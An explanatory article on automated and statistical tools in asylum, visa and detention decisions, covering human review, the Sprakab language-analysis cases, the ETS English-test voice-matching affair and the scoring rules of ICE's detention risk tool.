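# Statistical tools in asylum and immigration decisions and the failures of their oversight

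## How immigration decisions are made and what human review has to do

Governments use statistical and automated tools to help decide who may enter a country, who receives protection there, whom to detain and whom to deport. Some estimate the chance that a person will abscond. Others sort visa applications into queues or check whether an asylum seeker's speech matches how people speak in the country they say they come from. Since 2024, language models have also been used to summarise asylum interviews. An official usually makes the decision, and governments point to that official when critics object to the tool. Human review is the step at which the official accepts, changes or rejects the tool's output. Whether it protects anyone depends on what the official can find out about the case and what they are free to do about it.

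### The decisions and who takes them

A visa gives a foreign national permission to travel to a country for a stated purpose. Consular or immigration officers decide applications largely from documents, often without meeting the applicant.

Asylum is protection for refugees, whom the 1951 Refugee Convention defines as people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. In Britain, caseworkers at the Home Office, the interior ministry, take the first decision. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) describes two routes in the United States. An asylum officer from the Department of Homeland Security interviews people who come forward themselves, and can grant asylum but refers most cases to an immigration court. People whom the authorities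 have already caught make their claim in immigration court, as a defence against deportation. Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice and are not part of the independent judiciary.

Detention means holding a person while their case or deportation is pending, and officials can usually order it themselves. In the United States, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) make the first decision, which an immigration judge can sometimes reconsider at a bond hearing. Removal is the legal term for deportation. An American immigration judge usually orders it and ICE carries it out, while in Britain the Home Office does both.

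A person who loses may have a right of appeal, or only judicial review. On a full appeal, a judge re-examines the evidence and decides the facts afresh. An asylum seeker in Britain can appeal in this way to the First-tier Tribunal, and from there to the Upper Tribunal if the first judge made an error of law. Judicial review is narrower, because the court examines only whether the public body acted lawfully, meaning that it had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure and reached a conclusion open to a reasonable decision-maker. If it did not, the court normally sends the case back, and the official may refuse it again with better reasons. Britain generally gives no right of appeal to people it refuses an ordinary visitor visa, so they can only seek judicial review.

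An appeal can correct a tool's mistake without anyone examining the tool, because the tribunal weighs the evidence itself. An applicant who challenges a tool through judicial review has to know that officials used it and show that its use made the decision unlawful.

A British bill that passed from the Commons to the Lords on 18 November 2026 would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority, whose decisions could be appealed to the Upper Tribunal, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). The International Bar Association's *Immigration*, an article on rule-of-law objections to the plan, reports that the authority would sit within the Home Office, the department that made the original refusals.

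### The standard of proof in asylum

Asylum law requires less proof than criminal law, where guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt, or civil law, where a claim must be more likely true than not. The *Note on Burden and Standard of Proof in Refugee Claims* (1998) from UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, says persecution need only be "reasonably possible" and collects the national case law. The US Supreme Court held in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* that a person can have a well-founded fear of an event that is less than 50% likely. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, required a "reasonable degree of likelihood", partly because a mistaken refusal has grave consequences. Australia's High Court preferred "a real chance".

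Britain has since raised part of this threshold. For claims made on or after 28 June 2022, a statute divides the question in two, as the Upper Tribunal (2026) explained in a decision of 25 August. The decision-maker first asks whether, on the balance of probabilities, the applicant has a relevant characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, and in fact fears persecution because of it. The decision-maker then applies the lower standard, asking whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the applicant would suffer that persecution on return, with no state protection and no safe place elsewhere in the country. The judges added that applicants do not have to prove each separate fact to the higher standard under the statute, and that decision-makers must still weigh the evidence as a whole. They gave this guidance because they saw considerable uncertainty among lower judges about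 what the law required.

Refugees often flee without papers, and UNHCR notes that an adjudicator may have no evidence except the applicant's own statements. Trauma and time damage memory, so minor inconsistencies should not decide a case, and an applicant whose account is coherent and plausible should get the benefit of the doubt.

Both features make the work difficult for software. A model that returns the most probable outcome can be right that an applicant would probably be safe, but that does not settle whether the applicant is a refugee, since a person with a one-in-five chance of persecution may well be one. A program that flags discrepancies between two accounts picks out the kind of evidence that UNHCR tells adjudicators to treat with caution.

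### Why errors are hard to see

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a genuine refugee who is refused asylum is usually deported to a place of grave danger. The government does not normally track what happens to the person there, so the refusal stays on file as correct. David Ngaruri Kenney's case is an exception because he and Schrag wrote a book about it. He lost at every level of the American system, had to return to Africa and was nearly murdered there.

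Wrongful detentions and visa refusals are hard to detect for a different reason. A person whom ICE detains as likely to abscond cannot show that they would have turned up in court, and an applicant refused a visa cannot show that they would have gone home on time. Mistaken releases and visa approvals are easier to detect, because the person disappears or overstays. An agency that adjusts its tool to correct the errors it sees will therefore tend to make the tool harsher.

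This also undermines any claim that a tool is accurate. Asylum has no "ground truth" against which to compare a model's performance, according to *What "Real Risk" Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025), an essay by three scholars on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. Developers can measure how often a model agrees with past decisions, but those decisions include officials' mistakes, and a model can score well by repeating those mistakes.

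### The case for using tools

Supporters of these tools point first to existing backlogs. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, counts more than 11.5 million applications pending in June 2025 at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles asylum interviews and most applications for immigration benefits. The immigration courts had over 3.5 million cases waiting in July 2024. Delay itself harms applicants, who may be unable to work lawfully and remain exposed to deportation while they wait.

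Frankel, a law professor at Drexel University, suggests the U visa as the easiest place to start using software. It protects victims of certain crimes who help the police, and every application must include a certificate from a law enforcement official. A USCIS official testified that the initial background checks could take 15 to 30 days, yet applicants often wait more than two and a half years. Software could check each file and suggest which applications are genuine, leaving the harder ones to staff.

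Hiring more staff can also reduce backlogs. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the American immigration courts, hired over 300 permanent judges in fiscal year 2026. EOIR (2026) reported nearly 974,000 completed cases that year and a backlog more than 678,000 cases smaller than in January 2025. However, faster processing, whether through software or new staff, does not show that the decisions are good.

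The other argument concerns fairness. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues obtained records of some 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, and many more from the appeal bodies above them. They compared officials in the same building who decided claims from the same country. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. One New York judge was about 19 times as likely as a colleague to grant asylum to Albanians. The title *Refugee Roulette* refers to the clerk's random assignment of each case, which the three scholars thought was often the most important moment in the case.

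Random assignment also makes the figures meaningful, because over many cases each official should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. If the two Miami judges did receive similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 in every 100, and one of them would have been wrong each time, though the figures cannot show which. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, by TRAC, a research group that analyses court records, notes that the merits of cases differ, so some variation is innocent. It also reports that pressure to clear a backlog has widened such gaps in other administrative courts.

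Supervisors in the asylum offices already checked each officer's decision before the applicant received it, but the spread from 0% to 68% remained.

The right response to the study's findings is less clear. The study rejected quotas and recommended better training and more independent appeals. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who wrote a response for the *Stanford Law Review*, cautioned against drastic remedies, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Software that treats like cases alike would reduce the variation, but it could do so by refusing everyone whom the Miami judges disagreed about, many of them wrongly.

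Frankel goes further and proposes using the tools to protect decisions from political influence. Attorneys general can dismiss immigration judges at will and overturn the rulings of the immigration appeal board. The official position on whether victims of domestic violence can qualify for asylum changed in 2018, 2021 and 2025. Frankel suggests that software, because it has no career or agenda, could work "almost like an independent agency" and reach the same result whoever was in power. Bias might also be easier to correct in software than in a person, since engineers can reprogram and retest it.

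This depends on safeguards. Frankel wants an independent committee to re-examine each tool and the model to go through formal rulemaking with public comment, so that no official could quietly change it. Courts would also apply constitutional due process, which weighs the person's interest and the risk of error against the burden of a fuller procedure. Frankel concedes that the government has used AI mainly to find grounds for refusal, and that a bad tool can do harm faster than a bad official. The Biden administration's AI safeguards were easy for its successor to revoke because they were guidance, not formal rules.

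Recent events support Frankel's diagnosis. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 immigration judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of the number serving beforehand. Three-quarters of 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026 denied a larger share of asylum claims at the end of that period than at the start. The denial rate reached 94% in June 2026.

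They give less support to the remedy. A model trained on the decisions of 2026 would learn to refuse nearly everyone, and would keep refusing them after the officials who caused the change had left. A tool also cannot protect applicants from a change in the law it applies. NPR's *Trump effectively ended asylum* (2026) lists an asylum ban alongside the mass firings, and the Supreme Court is due to consider whether the changes are lawful. Frankel's remedy would work only where the law stayed the same, officials were bending it case by case, and the safeguards were already in force. The government applying the pressure would also have to agree to those safeguards.

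### How a tool shapes a decision that an official takes

A risk score is a number or grade, computed from facts about a person, that estimates the chance of an outcome such as absconding. The score does not prescribe a decision, but it changes the consequences the officer faces for each choice. An officer may be held responsible for releasing a person with a "high" score who then disappears, but will rarely be held responsible for detaining one who would have stayed.

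A triage tool sorts cases into queues or sets their level of scrutiny before an official decides them. It may be a rules-based tool, which applies conditions that people wrote, or a model that learned patterns from past data. Even if the tool gives the official no advice, it can affect the decision, because officials ask more questions about files in the slow queue and so find more possible grounds for refusal. They may only glance at files in the fast queue. If the agency then treats the slow queue's higher refusal rate as proof of risk, it is using an effect of the sorting to justify the sorting.

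A recommendation is a proposed action, such as detaining a person or refusing an application. The official can override it, but agreeing is often less work. Where officials must give written reasons only for an override, each override takes extra work.

Summaries do not recommend a decision, and their influence is the hardest to trace. An official who reads a one-page summary instead of the full interview cannot weigh a detail that the software left out, and can notice the gap only by going back to the transcript. Britain has tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews and another that condenses information about applicants' home countries.

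### What review needs

Two biases can make human review ineffective. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, which leads officials to approve too much of what the tool produces. Selective adherence is the tendency to follow the output when it fits one's existing beliefs and discount it when it does not. An official who does this may override the tool often and appear independent, even though all the overrides push decisions in the same direction. Researchers have tested officials for both biases in experiments.

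Useful review has four requirements:

- **Independent information.** The reviewer needs evidence that did not come through the tool. Someone who sees only a score can agree or disagree with it but cannot check it.
- **Time.** Reading a transcript takes far longer than reading its summary, and a target based on the summary rules out the transcript.
- **Authority to disagree.** An official who needs a manager's consent to override, or risks a poor appraisal for it, has that authority only on paper. European data protection law turns on a similar question, whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful.
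- **Feedback.** Reviewers improve by learning which of their decisions were wrong, and immigration work seldom tells them.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the quality of review matters. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then, as a share of all cases:

errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

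The first term is the tool's mistakes that the reviewer fails to correct, and the second is new mistakes that the reviewer adds. If a tool is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, it produces 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones.

| Reviewer | Tool errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *c* = 50%, *h* = 2% | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| *c* = 10%, *h* = 2% | 90 | 18 | 108 |

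The reviewer in the last row leaves more errors than no review at all. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides adds many errors. With *h* at 2%, the reviewer must catch more than 18% of the tool's errors to reduce the total. This threshold rises as the tool becomes more accurate. If the tool were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same 2% rate would add about 20 errors to a batch that began with 10, so even a reviewer who caught every original error would leave more errors than there were at the start.

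The total can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose the 100 wrong outputs are 50 wrongful refusals and 50 wrongful approvals, and a suspicious reviewer overrides only approvals. If the reviewer corrects all 50 wrongful approvals, *c* = 50%. If the reviewer also turns 18 correct approvals into refusals, total errors fall from 100 to 68, as in the middle row of the table, but wrongful refusals rise from 50 to 68.

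Agencies can easily count overrides, but they can't tell from the count whether review reduces errors. The reviewer in the last row makes 28 overrides, 10 right and 18 wrong. Another reviewer could make 28 and be right every time, which would leave 72 errors instead of 108. To distinguish the two reviewers, an agency would need to know the correct answer in each case, and in asylum it usually doesn't. It can come closer by giving a sample of files to a second official who does not see the tool's output. Where the two officials disagree, the agency at least knows which cases to look at again.

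## Language analysis and voice matching by contractors, from the 1990s

When an asylum seeker has no papers, their speech may be the best clue to where they grew up. Language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) produces a report on whether a person's speech fits the place they say they come from. Wilson (2016), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*, traces the practice to the Swedish immigration authority, which introduced it in 1993. Asylum applications had been rising across Europe, and politicians suspected that many applicants did not qualify. In Britain, applications rose from just over 4,000 in 1988 to more than 44,000 in 1991. The Swedish language analysis unit later traded as a company, Eqvator, and sold reports to other governments. Other suppliers followed in Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands. By 2012 the Home Office was using language reports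 in about 5% of asylum cases, at £350 a report.

### How a firm makes a language report

The British litigation concerned the Swedish firm Sprakab. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Secretary of State for Home Department v MN and KY* (2014) describes the firm's method. Sprakab works from a recorded interview, usually 20 to 30 minutes long. An analyst, who generally speaks the language, listens and notes features of pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary that might point to a region. The analyst then discusses them with a linguist with a university qualification, and together they decide which features are diagnostic of origin. In their report, they grade their conclusion as possible, likely, most likely or certain. Sprakab's manager estimated that about 60% of its reports supported the applicant.

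A single feature of pronunciation rarely establishes a speaker's origin. *LADO as forensic speaker profiling* (Foulkes, French and Wilson, 2019) gives the example of a speaker who makes an English "s" with the tongue near the upper teeth. The speaker may have a lisp, or may have grown up speaking Castilian Spanish or Bengali, where that sound is normal. The analyst has to check which other features occur alongside it, and a short recording may contain too few to tell.

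Checking a claim that someone comes from Mogadishu is also easier than working out where an unknown speaker comes from. An analyst can move from the first task to the second without anyone remarking on the change. After rejecting an applicant's claim to come from Somalia, the analyst may name Kenya as the country of origin, and officials may then try to deport the applicant there.

Even a correct language analysis report shows only where someone learned to speak, and Sprakab's manager accepted that such analysis cannot determine nationality. A Somali child who grew up among Kenyans may sound Kenyan and still be a Somali citizen with good reason to fear Somalia. In *LADO a conflict of paradigms*, Matras (2023) treats the handling of life histories, including migration and multilingualism, as one of the main controversies in the field.

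### Native speakers or trained linguists

Many of the analysts are native speakers without a degree in linguistics, which is also controversial. A group of 19 linguists issued eleven guidelines for the work in 2004, according to *Comments on the Decision of the Upper Tribunal in RB* (2011), a linguist's critique of the leading British case. The guidelines called for qualified linguists and distinguished their expertise from a native speaker's knowledge. Critics of the agencies add that people vary enormously in how well they notice features of speech and understand what those features indicate.

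Defenders of native-speaker analysts reply that linguists depend on published descriptions, which do not exist for many dialects. Foulkes and colleagues cite the hunt for a hoaxer who sent the police a tape during the Yorkshire Ripper murders of the 1970s. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis placed the voice in Sunderland from its vowels and consonants, but recommended asking local people to narrow the area because no survey was detailed enough. The police arrested the hoaxer in 2005, and he had lived within two miles of the area Ellis identified. *Language analysis still under strain*, a statement by the Swedish supplier Verified, also defends native-speaker analysts and cites an endorsement from the professional association of forensic phoneticians. Verified sells reports by such analysts, so it has a financial interest in defending them.

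As Muhammad Gombe observes, the two sides have argued largely on principle. Wilson ran one of the first experiments in 2009 and published revised results with Paul Foulkes in 2011. In the experiment, 42 listeners heard seven recordings of people speaking English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria. For each recording, they said how likely it was that the speaker was using Ghanaian English, and could answer "unsure". Some listeners were Ghanaians with no training in linguistics. The others, who all received a three-page guide to Ghanaian pronunciation, were British linguistics undergraduates, academic phoneticians and practising language analysts.

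The untrained Ghanaians were right 86% of the time and the professional analysts 50%. When "unsure" answers were left out, the phoneticians scored 81%, not significantly different from the Ghanaians, and the analysts scored 55%. The undergraduates scored 68%. A listener who answered "Ghanaian" every time would have scored five out of seven, or 71%, which is higher than the analysts' score.

That comparison also shows how much the percentages depend on the choice of voices, and there were only two Nigerian speakers. Unlike in their usual work, the analysts had short samples, no expertise in West African English and no native speaker to consult. The experiment suggests that experience as an analyst helps little with an unfamiliar variety, but given these limits it does not measure the accuracy of real reports.

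The listeners' confidence had no significant correlation with their accuracy, which matters for reports worded in terms of certainty. All four groups were more likely to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian than to reject a real Ghanaian. In an asylum case, rejecting the Ghanaian would be the false positive, because the report would contradict a truthful applicant. The groups also differed in which voices they found difficult. One recording misled 44% of the Ghanaians but 10% of the academics, and another misled 11% of the Ghanaians and 40% of the academics. This supports the view of Foulkes and colleagues that native speakers and linguists should work together.

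Language reports in real asylum cases can seldom be checked against the applicant's true origin. In 2007, a Dutch amnesty gave some previously refused applicants a chance to reveal their true identities, and the immigration service could then check 124 of its own reports. Tina Cambier-Langeveld published a study of eight of these cases in which an outside expert had also written a report. The service, which used native speakers supervised by linguists, had correctly rejected the claimed origin in all eight. The outside experts, mostly linguists who were not native speakers of the language they analysed, were right once, undecided twice and wrong five times.

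However, all eight applicants had given a false origin, so an analyst who disbelieved everyone would also have scored eight out of eight. The cases therefore cannot show how often the service contradicted people who were telling the truth. In one case, the service correctly doubted that a man came from Saudi Arabia but concluded that he was "definitely" from Iraq, when he was from Jordan.

The Swedish authority and Eqvator had earlier reported success rates of 82% to 89%. They counted a report as successful if the country it named accepted the deported person, but a border guard can let in someone who is not a citizen. Hoskin later ran a more direct test and found that Syrians identified Syrian speakers significantly more accurately than non-Syrians did, so native speakers can be useful if they come from the place in question. Germany has used software to recognise dialects since 2017.

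### Sprakab in the British courts

In the leading case, a woman known as RB said she belonged to the Bajuni minority and came from Koyama, a Somali island. The Law Society Gazette's *Appeal* recounts that the Home Office refused her asylum after Sprakab analysed her Kibajuni, the Bajuni language, and concluded that she was from Kenya. Three judges heard her case in February 2010 and used it to give other judges guidance. The Upper Tribunal's *RB (Linguistic evidence – Sprakab) Somalia* (2010) gave Sprakab's reports "considerable weight". It added that if a report was certain or nearly certain of its conclusion and gave detailed reasons, a judge would need little more to decide where the person came from.

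The judges had heard from Sprakab's manager and staff but from no opposing expert. RB's expert had died shortly before the hearing. Professor D. Nurse, a specialist in Swahili dialects, had reviewed about 50 Sprakab reports and thought it unwise to rely on them in deciding whether someone was a Somali Bajuni. The judges received his work only after the hearing and declined to treat him as an expert witness because nobody had cross-examined him. The Court of Appeal broadly approved their approach in 2012.

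Meanwhile MN and KY, who both said they came from Mogadishu, were appealing against refusals based on Sprakab reports. After an 18-minute telephone conversation with KY, Sprakab concluded that she spoke a variety of Somali found "with certainty" in Kenya and "with certainty" not in Somalia. The same Upper Tribunal judge dismissed both appeals late in 2010, saying that KY was "caught by" the ruling in RB and, in MN's case, that the RB ruling was binding. The Supreme Court disagreed in May 2014, and all five justices found for MN and KY.

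The Court did not exclude Sprakab's evidence. Immigration tribunals may consider material that an ordinary court would reject, so the argument is usually about how much weight it deserves. Lord Carnwath, who wrote the judgment, thought that using the phrase "little more" risked prejudging a question each tribunal had to decide for itself. A judge must examine the report critically alongside all the other evidence, even if the applicant has not produced an expert to challenge it. The report's weight depends on the strength of its reasoning, and the firm's own confidence adds nothing. He also wanted analysts to explain how they knew where a particular dialect was spoken, which Sprakab often left implicit.

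The Court was harsher about comments outside the analysts' expertise. KY's report said that her knowledge of her home area was deficient and sounded "rehearsed for the occasion". The first analyst had left Somalia for Sweden in 1990, when KY was about two, and had not been back. The Home Office conceded that the analysts had shown no expertise on the subject. Lord Carnwath wrote that the remark about rehearsal was one for an advocate to make, and that a language expert should not give opinions on whether a person is truthful. The original judges had relied on these comments as part of the expert evidence, and that error alone was enough to undermine their decisions.

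Sprakab identified its staff by codes such as EA20, saying that disappointed claimants had threatened some of them. Expert witnesses normally have to give their names, but the Court accepted an exception because the report was the work of an organisation whose methods were known, and because the tribunal could obtain the names if it needed them. The Court said RB had been wrong to make anonymity the general rule, and that each tribunal must ask whether it is still justified and whether it harms the applicant's case. Lord Carnwath suggested that each analyst should keep the same code throughout, and that Sprakab should disclose when a court had rejected that analyst's conclusions.

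He also said it was essential that the Home Office give the recording to any expert working for the applicant. The department must first show that its own evidence is sound, and cannot just hand over the recording and leave the applicant to disprove the report.

By the time KY's case reached the Supreme Court, she had been in Britain for five and a half years, and only the language report supported the refusal. Wilson reports that Home Office policy was never to base a decision on a language report alone. KY won outright because the Home Office agreed that it had no other material to support the refusal. MN's case went back to the tribunal.

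The judgment improved the rules for applicants who reach a tribunal with a competent lawyer, but it did not test the accuracy of the reports and cites no measured error rate for Sprakab. The firm's database of recordings was not open to outside review, so a judge who follows the Court's advice and asks how an analyst located a dialect may still be unable to check the answer.

### Matching voices in English tests

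In February 2014 the BBC's *Panorama* showed stand-ins taking the speaking part of an English test in place of visa applicants, and invigilators reading out the answers to the multiple-choice parts. The American organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS) provided the test, which was called the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC). ETS then used voice recognition software to search its recordings from 2011 onwards for the same voice under more than one name. It had never used the software on this test before.

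The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests worldwide, or 88%. Two listeners in the United States then checked each match independently. They confirmed 58% of the matches and rejected the other 42%, where they had at least some doubt. ETS classified the British tests as follows.

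| ETS's category | British tests | Share | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | 58% | Home Office cancelled the visa if it could identify the person |
| Questionable | 22,476 | 39% | Visa stood, but an extension required a new test and an interview |
| Released | 2,222 | 4% | ETS accepted the result |

Human listeners rejected a very high proportion of the matches, but a rejection seldom cleared the candidate. It usually changed their result from "invalid" to "questionable". ETS also changed some results to fit the overall pattern at the test centre. Its lists contain 462 more invalid tests than the listeners had confirmed, so some candidates may have lost their visas because of where they sat the test.

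The Home Office added no effective check of its own. Five civil servants visited ETS in 2014 and listened to a few recordings, but none had expertise in voice recognition. For two years the department acted on the results without independent expert advice, and it never had the access it needed to check ETS's classifications. Officials sent letters telling people with invalid results to leave the country immediately. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though some may have left for other reasons.

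### How many people ETS wrongly accused

Two voice experts from the same British firm made very different estimates. Philip Harrison suggested in a 2015 report, which Bindmans' *TOEIC Common Documents* lists as prepared for the National Union of Students, that the process could have misclassified up to 2,000 people. He assumed that the software was wrong about 1% to 20% of recordings and that human checkers could be wrong up to 30% of the time. Multiplying the two upper figures gives 6%, which is about 2,000 of the 33,663 invalid results. This calculation treats the software's and the checkers' mistakes as independent, but a bad recording could mislead both. Harrison found that half of the few recordings he heard were too poor for voice recognition analysis.

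The Home Office then commissioned Peter French, who co-wrote *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*. French started from a 2% error rate, which ETS had found in a pilot on a different English test. Because the listeners had rejected 42% of the matches, French concluded that the share of innocent people must be well below 1%, or fewer than about 350 people.

That conclusion depends on how well the listeners told false matches from true ones. If 2% of the 58,464 matches were false, there were about 1,170 false matches. If the listeners had rejected true and false matches at the same rate, 2% of the remaining matches would still have been false. To bring the share below 1%, they had to reject more than 71% of the false ones. They may well have done so, but nobody had measured their performance. French's starting point of 2% also implies that the listeners rejected more than 23,000 correct matches.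 French took the high rejection rate as a sign of caution, but it could also mean that the software did worse on this test than in the pilot.

Many people almost certainly cheated. The National Audit Office found that 92% of the invalid speaking tests had scores at the level of a fluent speaker, while people the software cleared had scores similar to those from other English tests. Courts had convicted 25 people involved in organising the fraud. But the auditors also found 100 invalid speaking tests with scores too low for study in Britain, which is odd if a hired expert took them. At least 3,700 multiple-choice tests that ETS treated as suspicious had marks too low for someone who had been given the answers. The Home Office had not investigated either group.

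Officials analysed the first 385 appeals that the department lost, up to September 2016. They found that 17% of the winners had proved their innocence and that cheating had not been proved in another 57% of cases. After that, the department stopped tracking why it lost appeals, although the reasons were some of the best evidence it had about false positives.

### Why applicants struggled to test the recordings

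An accused student's obvious defence was to listen to the recording and show that the voice was theirs, but at first ETS did not release recordings. It told one student that it had destroyed the data after two years. Bindmans, a law firm that represented dozens of students, said that others received short clips without the original files or any data showing when and where the recordings were made. In July 2016 experts for both sides said they could not be completely confident in ETS's evidence because of the missing data.

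Hearing the clip did not necessarily help. Some students heard a voice that was not theirs, which could mean a stand-in had taken the test or someone had attached the wrong file to their name. A student who had taken the test in London learned that the Home Office had placed him in Leicester that day. His bank records put him in London, but he was told he could still have sent someone else in his place.

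Many students also had trouble getting a hearing. The Immigration Act 2014 removed the direct right of appeal for many of them, so they could only seek judicial review or make a separate human rights claim. Others could appeal only after leaving Britain, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals gave too little protection.

### Why the tribunal changed its mind

In 2016 the Upper Tribunal heard the appeals of two students, SM and Qadir. At the time, courts assessed proof in stages, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Muhammad Shehzad and Another* (vLex). The Home Office first had to produce enough evidence of deception to call for an answer, and the student then had to give a plausible innocent explanation. Biggs calls this the "evidential pendulum" in *TOEIC 4 years on*, a talk on the litigation. If the explanation was plausible,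 the Home Office still had to prove dishonesty.

In its own summary of *SM and Qadir (ETS – Evidence – Burden of Proof)*, the tribunal found that the department had passed the first stage but failed the last, and referred to "multiple frailties" in the evidence. According to Richmond Chambers, the department failed because its two main witnesses had no qualifications in voice recognition, ETS gave no evidence, and the department did not challenge Harrison's report. The tribunal also found it "mildly astonishing" that ETS had refused to provide the two students' recordings.

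The ruling did not clear everyone else. Despite some assistance from ETS, another student, MA, lost a later appeal because the tribunal did not believe his account. In *2016 Parliamentary Question to the Home Office*, McDonald (2016) asked about reconsidering the cases of people the department had wrongly detained or removed. The minister, James Brokenshire, replied that the government was disappointed by the judgment.

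Six years later, in *DK and RK (ETS: SSHD Evidence, Proof) India* (2022), the tribunal reached a different view. It held that the Home Office's evidence was now "amply sufficient" to require an answer from anyone whose test ETS attributed to a stand-in. The voice matches were the same, but there was now more evidence alongside them. The department had commissioned French only in April 2016, after the tribunal announced its result in *SM and Qadir*. ETS's head of testing had since described the checks in a witness statement, and criminal courts had convicted organisers of the fraud.

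The Upper Tribunal (2022) also set out to assess all this evidence as a whole, which is statistically sound. Suppose that ETS's process confirmed a match for 60% of the people who used a stand-in and, wrongly, for 1% of those who did not. At a centre where 900 of 1,000 candidates cheated, ETS would correctly match 540 people and wrongly match one. If only 50 had cheated, it would correctly match 30 and wrongly match about 10, so about a quarter of the matches would be wrong. Proof of fraud at a centre therefore makes each match there more credible, but it also strengthens the case against any honest candidate who was wrongly matched there.

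The tribunal also restated that the Home Office must prove dishonesty on the balance of probabilities, and that the burden of proof does not switch between the parties. The student therefore never has to prove innocence, but in practice a student who cannot answer the department's evidence will lose. The recording that might provide an answer may be missing or impossible to authenticate.

The new material that the National Audit Office described in 2019 included no test of the voice matching on TOEIC recordings from known speakers. At a judicial review in January 2017, the Home Office had conceded that neither ETS's assessment nor the expert evidence could prove on its own that a particular person had cheated. Criminal courts have been more cautious about similar technology. *A segmentally-informed solution to automatic accent classification*, a study of speech software, notes that the court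 in *Slade* (2015) refused to admit evidence from an automatic speaker recognition system, partly because of doubts that anyone could explain the method to a jury.

After the 2022 ruling, the Home Office said in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that it saw no need for any major change in its approach. The Court of Appeal sided with the department the same year in *Akter* (New Law Journal, 2022). The court overturned a decision that a judge should have engaged with a critical report on the affair by a cross-party group of MPs.

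Most students who obtained redress by 2019 did so individually. People with invalid results had won 2,664 appeals, often on human rights grounds such as family life, which left the accusation of cheating unresolved. By then, 4,157 had permission to stay or had gained it, including 477 who had become British citizens. The Home Office, which had estimated its spending on the affair at £21 million, settled its claim against ETS's subsidiary for £1.6 million in 2018.

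Litigation was still continuing in February 2024, when the Upper Tribunal heard the appeal of Ruhul Amin Khan, a Bangladeshi man whom the Home Office accused of relying on an invalid ETS certificate. In 2025 the Court of Appeal again considered the burden and standard of proof in immigration fraud in *Amanat Chowdhury*, which 39 Essex Chambers (2025) lists among significant cases.

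## The American detention risk score, 2012 to 2026

Since 2012, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend whom to detain. People in American immigration detention have often not known that a score existed, whereas the students whom ETS accused of cheating knew that a contractor had analysed their voices. Evans and Koulish (2020) found in *Manipulating Risk* that ICE kept the result from detainees, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions.

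The two professors had to sue to see the scoring rules. In late 2014 they and three colleagues filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, replied that it had no records describing how the software measured risk. The parties signed a settlement in January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, under which DHS released the rules, the training materials and summary data on 1.4 million assessments. The professors had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, but DHS supplied none.

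### How the points add up

ICE piloted the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. It guided decisions on 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. The RCA is a rules-based tool, so officials chose every factor, the points for each and the thresholds between low, medium and high risk, and could change any of them.

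An officer runs the software after an arrest. The officer first asks about "special vulnerabilities", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole care of a child. The software then checks ICE's databases to see whether the law makes detention mandatory, for example because of the type of removal charge. Next, it calculates one score for danger to the public and another for flight risk.

The danger score comes mainly from criminal records. In the first version, the offence that brought the person to ICE's attention added 2 points if its severity was low, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if in the top category. Older convictions usually counted for less. Suspected gang membership added 7 points. A charge could count even if prosecutors had dropped it.

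The rules classed drunk driving and domestic violence as low-severity offences but gave them 7 points, the same as intentional homicide. The software also recommended a security level for people in detention, and for that purpose it scored both offences by their ordinary severity. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew the higher figure overstated the danger. The two calculations are hard to reconcile, since both rate the danger posed by the same person at about the same time.

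The flight score rises with signs that a person may abscond and falls with ties to the community. At first, a final removal order with no appeal pending added 5 points, and having no stable address added 2. Having a US citizen spouse or child subtracted 2 points. Living with close family, six months at one address, valid identification and having a lawyer each subtracted 1.

Suppose the police arrest a man for drunk driving. He has valid identification and has lived at the same address for a year with his wife and child, who are US citizens. Under the first version, he scores 7 for danger, which is medium. His family, address and identification bring his flight score to −5, just inside the low band. However, the training materials told officers to treat drunk driving as a sign of substance abuse, so the same charge counts twice and adds a point that makes him a medium flight risk, at −4.

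### From scores to a recommendation

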